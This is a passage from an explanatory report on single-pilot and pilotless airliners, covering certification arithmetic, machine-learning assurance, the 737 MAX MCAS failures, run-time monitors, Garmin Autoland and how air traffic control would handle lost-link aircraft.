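A ground pilot could cross-check the lone pilot's decisions or take over if that pilot fell ill. But Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that ground pilots would also get bored and face sudden surges of work, and that the data link would have to be secure and reliable. Like Harris, they see little to gain from giving every flight its own ground pilot. Training a flight attendant as a backup would avoid the need for a data link, but it would be hard to keep the attendant's flying skills fresh.

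Business jets provide some experience of single-pilot flying. The FAA based its case for ending the single-pilot exemption for some Cessna Citations partly on accident rates. Jets certified for two pilots but flown by one had about twice the accident rate of related models certified for one.

Both groups had only one pilot, so comparing them cannot show how much a second pilot would have helped. That would require comparing the same two-pilot Citations flown by one pilot and by two. The two groups' accident rates may differ because of the cockpits, the age of the aircraft or the pilots.

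The rates also counted accidents per aircraft instead of per flight hour. Suppose the jets in one group each fly 400 hours a year and those in the other each fly 200. If the first group has twice as many accidents per aircraft, the two groups have the same number of accidents per hour. If the first group flies 200 hours and the second flies 400, the first has four times as many accidents per hour.

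Still, the result is what one would expect if a lone pilot needs a cockpit designed for one. Regulators already apply that principle. The European certificates for single-pilot jets such as the Citation 525 and the HondaJet allow a single pilot only with the cockpit equipment and layout that EASA evaluated. The HondaJet's autopilot must also be working. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because an accident would kill fewer people, so an airline could not simply use these jets as a model.

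### Proving the "smart cockpit" with two pilots

EASA has not ruled out smaller crews, but it will consider new ways of operating only after advanced cockpit systems have shown a safety benefit in normal service. Its 2025 safety plan concentrates on developing these systems and using them on ordinary two-pilot flights. A future "Smart Cockpit" would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and guard against security threats.

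It makes sense to test these systems on two-pilot flights before reducing the crew. If a detector misses a drowsy pilot, a colleague is still there to notice, and the airline learns about the failure without an accident. When a program warns that the chosen airport is closed, engineers can record whether it was right and whether the crew had already noticed. The systems could also make two-pilot flights safer, even if no airline ever flies with fewer pilots.

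Two-pilot flights can provide some of the necessary evidence fairly quickly. If pilots notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague twice per 1,000 flight hours, engineers could test a detector on 30 such cases in about 15,000 hours. Observing 30 medical incapacitations would take about 67 million hours, so engineers would need simulations or hospital data to test the detector on those.

Researchers cannot learn from two-pilot flights how people behave when they are really alone. A pilot with a colleague in the next seat is less likely to be bored or to fall asleep unnoticed, and has someone to explain a decision to. Larger simulator experiments could help, with perhaps a hundred crews instead of nine, real sleep at night and a comparison group of normal crews. Manufacturers would also have to let researchers test the cockpit they intend to build.

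## Whether certification can show that an autonomous aircraft is safe

A simulator experiment with a hundred crews could uncover a mistake that one pilot in 20 makes. But regulators want the worst failures to be so rare that no aircraft of a given type ever has one, and no experiment of a practical size can measure a rate that low. Engineers therefore use how they designed and built the aircraft to argue that such failures are rare enough. This approach has worked well for machinery that follows fixed rules under a crew's supervision. It becomes much harder when some of the machine's behaviour is learned from data, and when nobody is aboard to deal with whatever the engineers missed.

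### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers seeking approval for an airliner system list the ways it could fail and rank each failure by the harm it could do. The rank determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly they must develop any software involved.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Rough limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
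| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E |

Three of these classes depend partly on how much harder the crew must work, which is awkward for an aircraft without a crew.

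According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit of one in a billion hours comes from a target of less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems in every 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. EASA plans to use the same limit for electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities.

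European guidance, as summarised by the training company Sofema Aviation Services (2024), calls such a failure "extremely improbable". A companion piece from the company explains that this means nobody expects the failure to happen in the working life of all the aircraft of one type. A thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would fly 75 million hours. A single failure exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of happening in that time. If all 100 possible failures were at the limit, the fleet would have seven or eight accidents on average, so most of these failures have to be much rarer than the rules require.

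Besides showing that a dangerous failure is improbable, engineers must assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the aircraft survives. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), since replaced, the FAA also told them to assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combination of failures was extremely improbable.

Software needs different treatment from hardware because it doesn't wear out. An error is present from the start and causes a failure when certain inputs trigger it. Engineers therefore follow a standard called DO-178C instead of assigning software a failure rate. The standard requires more evidence at level A than at level D.

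Much of that evidence consists of tracing between requirements, code and tests. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when the air in the cabin becomes as thin as it is at 10,000 feet. Engineers break this down into smaller requirements: read the pressure sensor, convert the reading to an altitude, compare it with 10,000, and sound the horn. A programmer writes code for each one, and a tester checks that the horn stays silent at 9,900 feet and sounds at 10,100. The tester also measures which parts of the code the tests have run. If some of the code never ran, either a test is missing or the programmer wrote something that wasn't in the requirements. Tracing from the requirements to the code should reveal any requirement that was never implemented, such as the rule about duplicate waypoints at NATS.

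### A component that nobody wrote by hand

Suppose the requirement is to find the runway in a camera image, which a system learns to do from examples instead of written rules. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains that tracing fails here. The numbers set during training replace the detailed requirements. Engineers can trace the program that uses these numbers, but they can't trace an individual number, such as 0.0372, to a requirement about snow.

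Measuring which code the tests have exercised doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network uses every neuron for every input, so a single picture can exercise 100% of it. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, which all want such systems approved.

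Engineers also normally examine how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. This method can miss a detector that mistakes a freshly cleared taxiway for a runway, because no part has broken. The FAA accepts that engineers may be unable to identify such behaviour in advance, and suggests heavy stress testing of the component, followed by more tests in the complete aircraft.

Engineers train a neural network on powerful computers, then often have to convert it to run on the aircraft's much smaller computer. The converted version can behave slightly differently, so they need to test it too.

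Engineers can, however, freeze the numbers in a learned component once training stops, so that the same picture always produces the same answer. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and thinks its existing regulations can cover it, although engineers will need new ways to show that they comply. "Learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, is a much harder problem, because an aircraft that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June. The FAA has given learning AI a lower priority. With learned AI, airlines could still send flight data to the manufacturer to train a better version, but that version would need its own safety evidence before anyone installed it.

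### Three billion hours of testing

If engineers can't trace a component, they might simply fly it until they are satisfied. The arithmetic rules this out for the worst failures.

If a failure happens at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. At that rate, λT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. To show that a failure is rarer than one in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 1,000 years to log that many.

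If the failure happened once during testing, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then changed the software to correct it, they would have to argue that the hours logged before the change still counted.

A million copies of a simulator, running day and night, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months, so computing power isn't the main obstacle. But the simulations, like simulated flight plans, would include only problems that somebody had thought of.

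Engineers can use design evidence to show that a very rare failure would require several other failures to happen together, each common enough to test. Suppose an aircraft has two computers, either of which can fly it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can test that rate by running a hundred units on laboratory benches for about four months, which gives 300,000 hours of running. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both computers on a one-hour flight is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit.

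That result depends on both computers working at the start of the flight. Suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. On average, the backup will be out of order 0.5% of the time, and the aircraft will lose both computers about once in 20 million hours, which is 50 times too often. The FAA's current guidance therefore deals separately with hidden failures.

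It also depends on the two computers failing independently, which they won't do if they share a software error, as NATS discovered. Engineers can use different software in each, or rely on the tracing and testing to find shared errors. Tracing and testing show that competent people looked hard for mistakes, but they don't measure a failure rate. The airlines' safety record suggests that this usually works, though it missed the flaw that pitched Qantas 72 down, which took 28 million flight hours to appear. Engineers can't look for mistakes in a learned component in the same way, so they have less evidence to make up for the missing 3 billion hours.

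### The pilots that Boeing counted on

Certification also relies on the crew. When engineers rank a failure, they consider what trained pilots would do about it, and one that pilots should handle easily gets a lower rank and a looser limit. That judgement was wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died in crashes.

The MAX had a new automatic function called MCAS, which Harris describes as meant to prevent an excessive angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS would push again about five seconds after they released it.

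Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS moved the tail by mistake, pilots would notice within seconds, correct the movement and, if it continued, use an existing checklist to switch off the motor that moved the tail. They therefore classed the failure as major rather than catastrophic in normal flight, which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. US investigators later found that Boeing had tested the assumption about pilots in a simulator by moving the tail, without reproducing the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A real fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

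In October 2018, a Lion Air captain countered MCAS, the software pushing the aircraft's nose down, more than 20 times after leaving Jakarta. He then handed over to the first officer, who lost control, and the crash killed all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the wheel for adjusting the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

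The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. So the recovery Boeing expected was possible, but only one crew in three achieved it. If 99% of crews could recover, at least two crashes in three such emergencies would happen only about once in 3,400 sets of three. (This assumes that no other crew quietly dealt with the same fault and never reported it.)

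MCAS did not use machine learning, and its software did what its designers had specified. The danger came from a loop in which MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down, the pilot corrected and MCAS pushed it down again. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that standard safety assessment methods are poorly suited to such loops. The methods were designed for parts that break, and they work poorly for human performance or for systems that keep reacting to each other.

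Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once per event. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) implements that instruction. Under the new guidance, manufacturers can still count on the crew to act. Harris also mentions accusations that the FAA had failed to oversee Boeing independently, and better documents won't help much if nobody outside the company challenges their assumptions.

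### When no crew can step in

Without pilots, the same sensor fault would presumably have destroyed all three aircraft. An engineer designing a pilotless 737 would have had to classify the fault as catastrophic and could not have relied on one sensor. The permitted failure rate would also have fallen from one in 100,000 hours to one in a billion.

Engineers must likewise reassess every failure that they now expect a crew to handle. A few become less serious. For example, a cargo aircraft with nobody aboard can lose cabin pressure without hurting anyone. For the rest, designers must make the failure much rarer or find another safeguard. A ground pilot could provide one if the data link works and there is enough time, but on the MAX a ground pilot would have received the same false warnings as the crew. A second machine could check the first, or the operator could fly only where a failure would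 do little harm, such as along a river with few boats.

In its roadmap, the FAA says that responsibility moves from the operator to the designer as machines take over work from people. The agency refuses to call an AI system a co-pilot or crew member because a machine cannot be accountable. If a pilotless aircraft responds wrongly to a storm, the manufacturer can't blame the aircraft the way companies have blamed pilots for accidents.

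### Europe writes the rules first

EASA and the FAA broadly agree on the problem, but EASA is writing general rules before it approves many systems, while the FAA is approving simple systems first and learning from them.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI into levels by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. Applicants must show that a system works safely in its operational design domain, the conditions they have declared for it. They must also explain its outputs to the people who use it, give those people a realistic role, and monitor the system after it enters service. EASA says that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, as the 737 MAX shows.

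For a learned component, EASA replaces part of the tracing with what it calls learning assurance. An applicant with a runway detector would have to document where its training and test pictures came from, show that they include enough snow and low sun, and keep some out of training for a fair test. EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the detector could perform on pictures it hasn't seen. Setting that limit is very difficult, because a limit calculated from one collection of pictures may not hold for a kind of weather that none of them show. EASA has funded research into how to do this.

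Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It will also accept only learned components that were trained in advance on examples with known answers. So for now its rules exclude the components that a pilotless airliner would need most.

EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it planned a second for 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that for the first time explores level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent. These documents are not yet finished rules for pilotless aircraft. Meanwhile, EASA has applied its earlier guidance to individual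 projects through special conditions.

EASA's 2023 plan forecast fully autonomous airliners for around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). AI has improved so quickly since then that the forecast is now a poor guide to what machines will be able to do. It may be a better guide to when these aircraft will be approved, because approval depends on evidence that greater capability doesn't automatically produce.

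### America starts with a cruise-altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests a good altitude to the pilot, is one of the small steps that the FAA's roadmap favours. Conventional software could calculate this altitude, but a small neural network does it with much less computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data, the conditions it was meant for and its test results. The company and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show that the function complied with the rules.

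The function is level D because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. On a pilotless aircraft, the same network might choose the altitude itself, and a mistake could be much more serious. The agreement is still useful experience in deciding what evidence to ask for.

The FAA thought in 2024 that regulators might agree on methods for critical learned components in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It planned papers on particular uses for early 2026 and gave no date for general guidance. In late September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. Bills in both chambers of Congress would streamline type certification for new kinds of aircraft such as electric air taxis, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

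Because aircraft cross borders, manufacturers want both regulators to accept one standard. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025) describes a draft that covers only models that are frozen after learning from examples with known answers, and only up to level C. The draft leaves out cybersecurity and the needs of the people who use the system, which other groups are studying. A later edition should cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

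The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

The FAA's deeper objection, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft standard places too much emphasis on how engineers develop a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. The FAA wants measurements such as the model's expected error and how much a small change in the input alters the output. It has a point, since a careful process can still produce a bad model. But measurements of the finished model run into the 3-billion-hour problem, so regulators will probably need both kinds of evidence.

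The limit to level C also protects people only if engineers rank failures correctly. Boeing's engineers ranked the MCAS failure in normal flight as major, which corresponds to level C.

### A simple machine to watch the clever one

Another remedy, called run-time assurance, avoids having to prove that the learned component is safe. Engineers let it fly the aircraft, but add a monitor that checks what it does and a simple backup that takes over if the component goes outside set limits.

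Suppose a camera system guides an aircraft towards a runway. A monitor compares the aircraft's path with satellite positions and a stored map. If the aircraft is more than 15 metres off the centre line close to the ground, a backup system makes it climb away. Engineers can write both the monitor and the backup as ordinary software and trace every line, even if nobody can explain how the camera system recognises a runway.

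Using a monitor to check the camera system makes the testing far more manageable. Say the camera system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 landings, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those mistakes. A dangerous mistake then gets through once in 100 million landings. To support the claimed miss rate, engineers would need to show that the monitor catches about 30,000 dangerous mistakes in a row, and they can create those mistakes in a simulator. However, the simulated mistakes must resemble real ones. If the monitor and the camera system both depend on the same faulty satellite signal, the monitor may not detect an error that takes the aircraft onto the taxiway.

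In its roadmap, the FAA asks why engineers would use a backup only as a backup if it can guarantee safety. In this example, they would do so because the backup can only climb away and can't land the aircraft. This is also a weakness, since the aircraft still has to land before it runs out of fuel. If snow confuses the camera system at Denver, it may do the same at every nearby airport. The backup then needs another way to land, such as a radio beam, which makes it more complex.

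The method therefore suits individual functions better than a whole flight. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 final report on three years of US research, assessed run-time assurance and other methods. It concluded that AI would still need new standards and certification processes.

### A safety case for the whole operation

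Even a perfect method for certifying the aircraft would not cover the people and equipment on the ground. Harris points out that certification treats an aircraft as a self-contained product. But once a dispatcher or ground pilot takes over part of the crew's work, that person's training, screen and data link affect the flight's safety as much as a sensor on the wing does.

Suppose an aircraft's designers assume that a ground pilot will respond to a warning within 10 seconds. The airline, unaware of this assumption, assigns each ground pilot eight aircraft. The company that runs the data link allows interruptions of up to 20 seconds. All three may comply with their own rules, but together they have built a system that can't meet the designers' assumption. Boeing's assumptions about pilots failed in much the same way, because the airlines that trained the pilots didn't know what Boeing was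 relying on.

Harris proposes a safety case for the whole operation, alongside the usual certification of the aircraft. The safety case would start with a target, such as no more fatal accidents than two-pilot flights have, and divide it among the aircraft, the ground staff and the procedures. Every assumption would need evidence and somebody responsible for keeping it true. Before giving its ground pilots ten aircraft instead of eight, an airline would have to reopen the case.

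Regulators already use safety cases for drones, and airlines use similar reasoning in their own safety management. For single-pilot airliners, the combined approach is still a proposal and would need international agreement. The company that writes the safety case wants approval, and a long, well-organised argument can make thin evidence look solid. The regulator would therefore need enough experts in ground operations and AI, as well as aircraft design, to look for what the argument leaves out.

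### What regulators have approved so far

The EHang EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with 16 propellers, is the clearest case of a regulator approving a pilotless passenger aircraft. China's aviation authority granted its type certificate in October 2023, under special conditions written for this design, and certified the first operators in March 2025. The approval for passengers covers only sightseeing from approved sites. The aircraft flies low on pre-programmed routes while people on the ground monitor it.

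Those limits account for much of the aircraft's safety. The operator can check a short route for obstacles, keep other aircraft away and cancel the flight in bad weather. Following a fixed route is also automation in the strict sense, so engineers can trace and test it in the traditional way. The certificate therefore shows that a regulator can approve an aircraft with no pilot aboard, but not that it could approve one that chooses its own route around a storm.

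If the 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei lasted five minutes each, they totalled only about 417 hours, so nearly all the confidence in the aircraft's safety has to come from the design, the testing and the restrictions.

The FAA has certified Garmin's Autoland in several small aircraft, but its reliability target is much easier to meet because the system is seldom used. US airline pilots have 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. At that rate, a system that failed in one emergency landing out of 100 would cause an accident about once in 220 million flight hours. If the same system landed every flight, one flight in 100 would crash.

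Reliable Robotics wants approval for routine use of its autonomous flight system. The FAA has accepted the requirements for the system and approved the company's certification plan, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*. The plan sets out which rules apply and what evidence the company must provide, so approving it does not certify the system. In April 2026, the company raised $160 million, partly to assemble what its chief executive called a "mountain of evidence" for certifying an uncrewed Cessna Caravan (DroneXL, 2026). It hopes to have FAA certification in 2028 (Alcock, 2026, *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million For Autonomous Flight*).

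According to *Flying*, the system will at first fly with one pilot aboard, who can step in while the company gathers experience. Starting with small cargo aircraft also helps, because the required level of safety is lower. For some small drones, the FAA thinks level D software may be enough even for a system that could cause a loss of control.

If 300 Caravans each flew 1,000 hours in a year and no pilot had to rescue one, that would show that such rescues are needed less than once in 100,000 hours. This would be strong evidence for small cargo aircraft, since the pilots who fly them now also make mistakes. But the limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner is 10,000 times stricter.

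## Whether air traffic control can work with aircraft that have no pilot on board

An uncrewed cargo aircraft that passed every certification test would still have to share airways and runways with airliners. Controllers direct airliners by talking to pilots in the cockpit, who listen, answer and look out of the window. Only some of that work is easy to hand to a machine or a pilot on the ground.

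### How controllers keep aircraft apart

Air traffic control divides airspace into sectors, each with its own radio frequency and a controller or small team. When an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, the controller arranges the handover with the next sector's controller and gives the pilot the new frequency. A machine could switch frequencies by itself, but if a pilot on the ground does the talking, the radio relay has to work in every sector along the route.

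Within a sector, the controller usually keeps aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally (3 near many airports) or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Under FAA rules, the 1,000-foot minimum applies up to 41,000 feet for eligible aircraft. A pilotless aircraft would need nothing new to keep these distances, because autopilots already hold a course and altitude well.

Spoken clearances are harder to replace. The controller says "descend to 8,000 feet", the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. A ground pilot could do this over a relay, but the slight delay makes it easier to talk over somebody else. A computer could try to understand the speech, or the controller could send the clearance as text, which many airliners can already receive and which suits a machine best. But the US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that these text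 systems have weak authentication and that an attacker could send a false message cancelling a clearance. Anyone with the right radio can also imitate a controller's voice, but a crew may find the instruction odd and question it.

The controller and pilots in a sector share one voice channel, and only one person can speak at a time. This limits how many aircraft a controller can handle, but it also lets pilots overhear useful information. A pilot about to cross a runway may stop after hearing the controller clear another aircraft to land on it. A pilotless aircraft would need to receive that information as data, or have software that could follow the radio conversations.

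Pilots must look out for other aircraft whenever the weather allows and stay "well clear" of them. Controllers can't take over this job everywhere, because many small aircraft legally fly without talking to a controller. An aircraft with no pilot on board therefore needs detect-and-avoid equipment to do it.

### Turning "well clear" into feet and seconds

US rules don't say how far "well clear" is, so pilots judge it by eye. A computer needs a number. The US definition for larger drones treats two aircraft as too close only when all of these are true:

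- They are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- Their altitudes differ by no more than 450 feet.
- They are no more than 35 seconds apart, by a modified measure of time, or already within 4,000 feet.

The obvious measure of time is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. It works badly when aircraft drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, two aircraft that are 35 seconds apart are only about 1,200 feet from each other, and a small turn by either could cause a collision. The definition therefore uses

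τ = (r² − D²) / (r × v)

where r is the horizontal distance, v is the closing speed and D is 4,000 feet. This time reaches zero when the aircraft are still 4,000 feet apart. At 20 knots, the 35-second limit now falls at about 4,600 feet. At a closing speed of 400 knots it falls at about 24,300 feet, or 4 nautical miles.

That is a problem for a small drone whose radar detects traffic at only 3.5 nautical miles, because a fast aircraft would already be too close when detected. Researchers have looked at defining a smaller zone, such as a simple cylinder around the drone. With a cylinder 2,200 feet in radius, the same radar would give 28 seconds' warning of an aircraft closing at 400 knots. In 2017 AOPA, the US association of private pilots and aircraft owners, reported a working definition for small drones that used an even smaller zone.

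| Standard | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers' separation in cruise | 30,400 feet (5 nautical miles) | 1,000 feet | None |
| "Well clear" for larger drones | 4,000 feet | 450 feet | 35 seconds |
| Cylinder for drones with small radars | 2,200 feet | 450 feet | None |
| Small drones, 2017 working definition | 2,000 feet | 250 feet | None |

Detect and avoid must also be compatible with TCAS, the equipment on airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. Otherwise the two systems could tell both aircraft to climb or both to descend. US designers therefore restrict the climb or descend advice that a drone's system gives when the aircraft are less than about 50 seconds apart and close in altitude.

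Aircraft routinely pass close to one another near airports, so the separation boundary defined for larger drones triggers too many alerts there. In the NASA simulation reported in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, drone pilots had trouble telling real conflicts from aircraft that were safely separated. They responded more slowly than pilots in earlier experiments away from airports, and lost separation more often and more severely. A smaller boundary would reduce the alerts but leave pilots less time to react to real conflicts.

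The sensors drones use to detect other aircraft also have gaps. Most US drones with permission to fly beyond their operator's sight rely heavily on ADS-B, a signal that broadcasts an aircraft's position. Gliders, crop sprayers and some helicopters don't have to transmit it. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* reports that much of the equipment that could detect such aircraft is too heavy, too expensive or too prone to interference. An ASTM standard, the *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, covers how drones avoid crewed aircraft but postpones the question of how they avoid each other. In October 2026, the FAA was still funding detect-and-avoid research as part of a $12 million package (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research*).

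### A lost link, minute by minute

If an uncrewed cargo turboprop cruising at 21,000 feet over Nebraska loses its link to the ground pilot, the controller faces much the same problem as when an airliner's crew is incapacitated. The closest thing to a tested timeline for such an emergency comes from SOLO, a European research project led by Airbus that simulated airliners with incapacitated crews. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, describes the project.

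When the link between the ground pilot and the aircraft fails, the controller sees nothing unusual for about the first half-minute. Short interruptions are common, so the aircraft waits before treating the link as lost. If the ground pilot's radio works through the aircraft, the voice connection fails too, and a controller who gives an instruction to descend hears no reply and repeats it.

After about a minute, the aircraft's transponder switches to 7400, the code US controllers recognise as a lost link. The controller stops giving the aircraft instructions and checks what it is programmed to do. Meanwhile, the ground pilot telephones a supervisor at the control centre, who passes the message to the controller. Controllers in the SOLO project worried that a similar chain, from the airline to the supervisor to the controller, would be slow and prone to error.

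The aircraft keeps to its route at first. In the simulations it did so for seven minutes in cruise, or three near its destination. At 240 knots, it covers 28 nautical miles in seven minutes. During this time the controller moves other aircraft, for example by giving a new altitude to an airliner that would have crossed at 21,000 feet, and warns the next sector.

In the eighth minute, the aircraft turns towards the airport stored for such cases. A controller who has the planned route can simply direct other traffic around the aircraft, but one who doesn't has to keep a much larger area clear.

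The link may return in the twelfth minute, perhaps halfway through a descent. The ground pilot then has to tell the controller who is flying and agree on a new clearance before changing anything. If the link stays down, the tower must keep the runway free. SOLO's partners tested stopping other landings when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and suggested extending the distance to 50.

Controllers have a standard procedure for an airliner whose radio fails, but in that case the pilots can still see other traffic and whether the runway is blocked. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, points out that there is no standard procedure for automatic emergency systems.

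### A King Air lands itself in Colorado

Controllers first handled a real, complete automatic emergency landing on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the flight, which had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure at 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency descent mode and Garmin Autoland then engaged automatically.

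Autoland selected a runway at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It wrongly announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and gave the aircraft's position, the runway and the time to landing, which one message gave as 19 minutes. Both pilots were conscious, but Autoland uses fixed messages, and the one it sends before landing always includes "pilot incapacitation".

The crew had left the system on because they were in icing cloud over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also mentioned Autoland's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The pilots could watch the system or switch it off, but they couldn't take back the radio while it kept flying the plane. Another pilot heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, make a few calls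 on the emergency frequency and then stop.

The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio. The controller told another pilot to land and stop, cleared the King Air to land on any runway, and read out the wind in case anyone was listening. When the King Air was two miles from landing, the controller told another pilot to hold because the airport was closed, without knowing when it would reopen. Autoland stops the aircraft on the runway and shuts down the engines, so someone else has to move it.

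Garmin's Emergency Autoland can do little to accommodate other traffic. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), it does not account for other aircraft, may choose a runway against the flow of traffic, and won't abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. The CAA also warns that Autoland ignores TCAS instructions, while IFATCA says it can follow them. IFATCA appears to rely on a trade magazine for this, so the CAA's warning is stronger evidence, though software versions may differ. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020) told controllers that the system did not consider closed runways. Newer software can read digital closure notices, but not every aircraft has it.

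All this is acceptable in an emergency, when the alternative may be a crash. It is also very rare. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded real-world activation. (IFATCA does mention a Cirrus jet near Austin in 2024 on which the system came on twice, for ten seconds each time, after something struck the aircraft. The pilot landed normally.)

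### From one aircraft to many

A controller can protect one aircraft that doesn't respond by moving all the others. If two unresponsive aircraft are heading for each other, the controller can't move either, and only their own equipment can keep them apart.

How often this could happen depends on the number of aircraft. Suppose each pilotless aircraft loses its link for one minute in every 1,000, and the failures are independent. With 100 aircraft flying over a region, two or more would be out of contact at once for about seven minutes a day. With 1,000, this would happen more than a quarter of the time. Most of the aircraft out of contact would be far apart, but controllers would be working around lost links throughout the day. The failures might not be independent, since one satellite or ground station could serve hundreds of aircraft.

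Runways would also lose capacity. An aircraft averaging 180 knots takes about eight minutes to cover the last 25 nautical miles. If the tower stopped other landings for that time, a runway that handles 40 an hour would lose five or six for each such arrival, or 11 if the tower stopped them when the aircraft was 50 miles out. Towing the aircraft away would add to the loss. A busy airport could absorb this once a month, but not every hour.

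Automated messages would also crowd the radio frequency. Autoland repeats its message every 90 seconds when the aircraft is close to its destination. If each message takes 12 seconds, seven aircraft on one frequency would leave six seconds in every 90 for everyone else. SOLO's designers plan to have the aircraft wait for a gap in the conversation, but they had not considered letting a controller ask it to repeat a message.

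Different manufacturers' systems also behave differently. IFATCA gives the example of systems that descend automatically after a loss of cabin pressure. Dassault's turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet. The Airbus A350's may continue straight ahead or move about 3 nautical miles to the right of its route, and its target altitude is normally 10,000 feet. A controller can look up what one descending aircraft will do, but would not have time if five types were descending at once.

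IFATCA wants common behaviour and radio phrases, as well as training, and argues that controllers should not be held responsible for a collision risk that an unstandardised machine creates. Its members have an obvious interest in avoiding that responsibility, but SOLO's advisers could not say who is responsible for separation when the aircraft chooses its own path. An airline would need that answer before flying such an aircraft routinely. The simulations were also easier than real life, because the controllers taking part knew that crews were going to collapse, and IFATCA calls the simulations unrealistically "perfect".

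### Joining the system or building another

One solution is to let controllers handle a pilotless aircraft like any other. A pilot on the ground answers the radio, the aircraft follows clearances, and detect-and-avoid equipment replaces the onboard pilot's lookout for other traffic. Joby's flight across the United States worked roughly like this. This approach doesn't require rebuilding air traffic control first, and the aircraft can use any airport where its equipment works. But every flight still takes up a controller's attention and radio time, so the number of aircraft can't grow much faster than the number of controllers.

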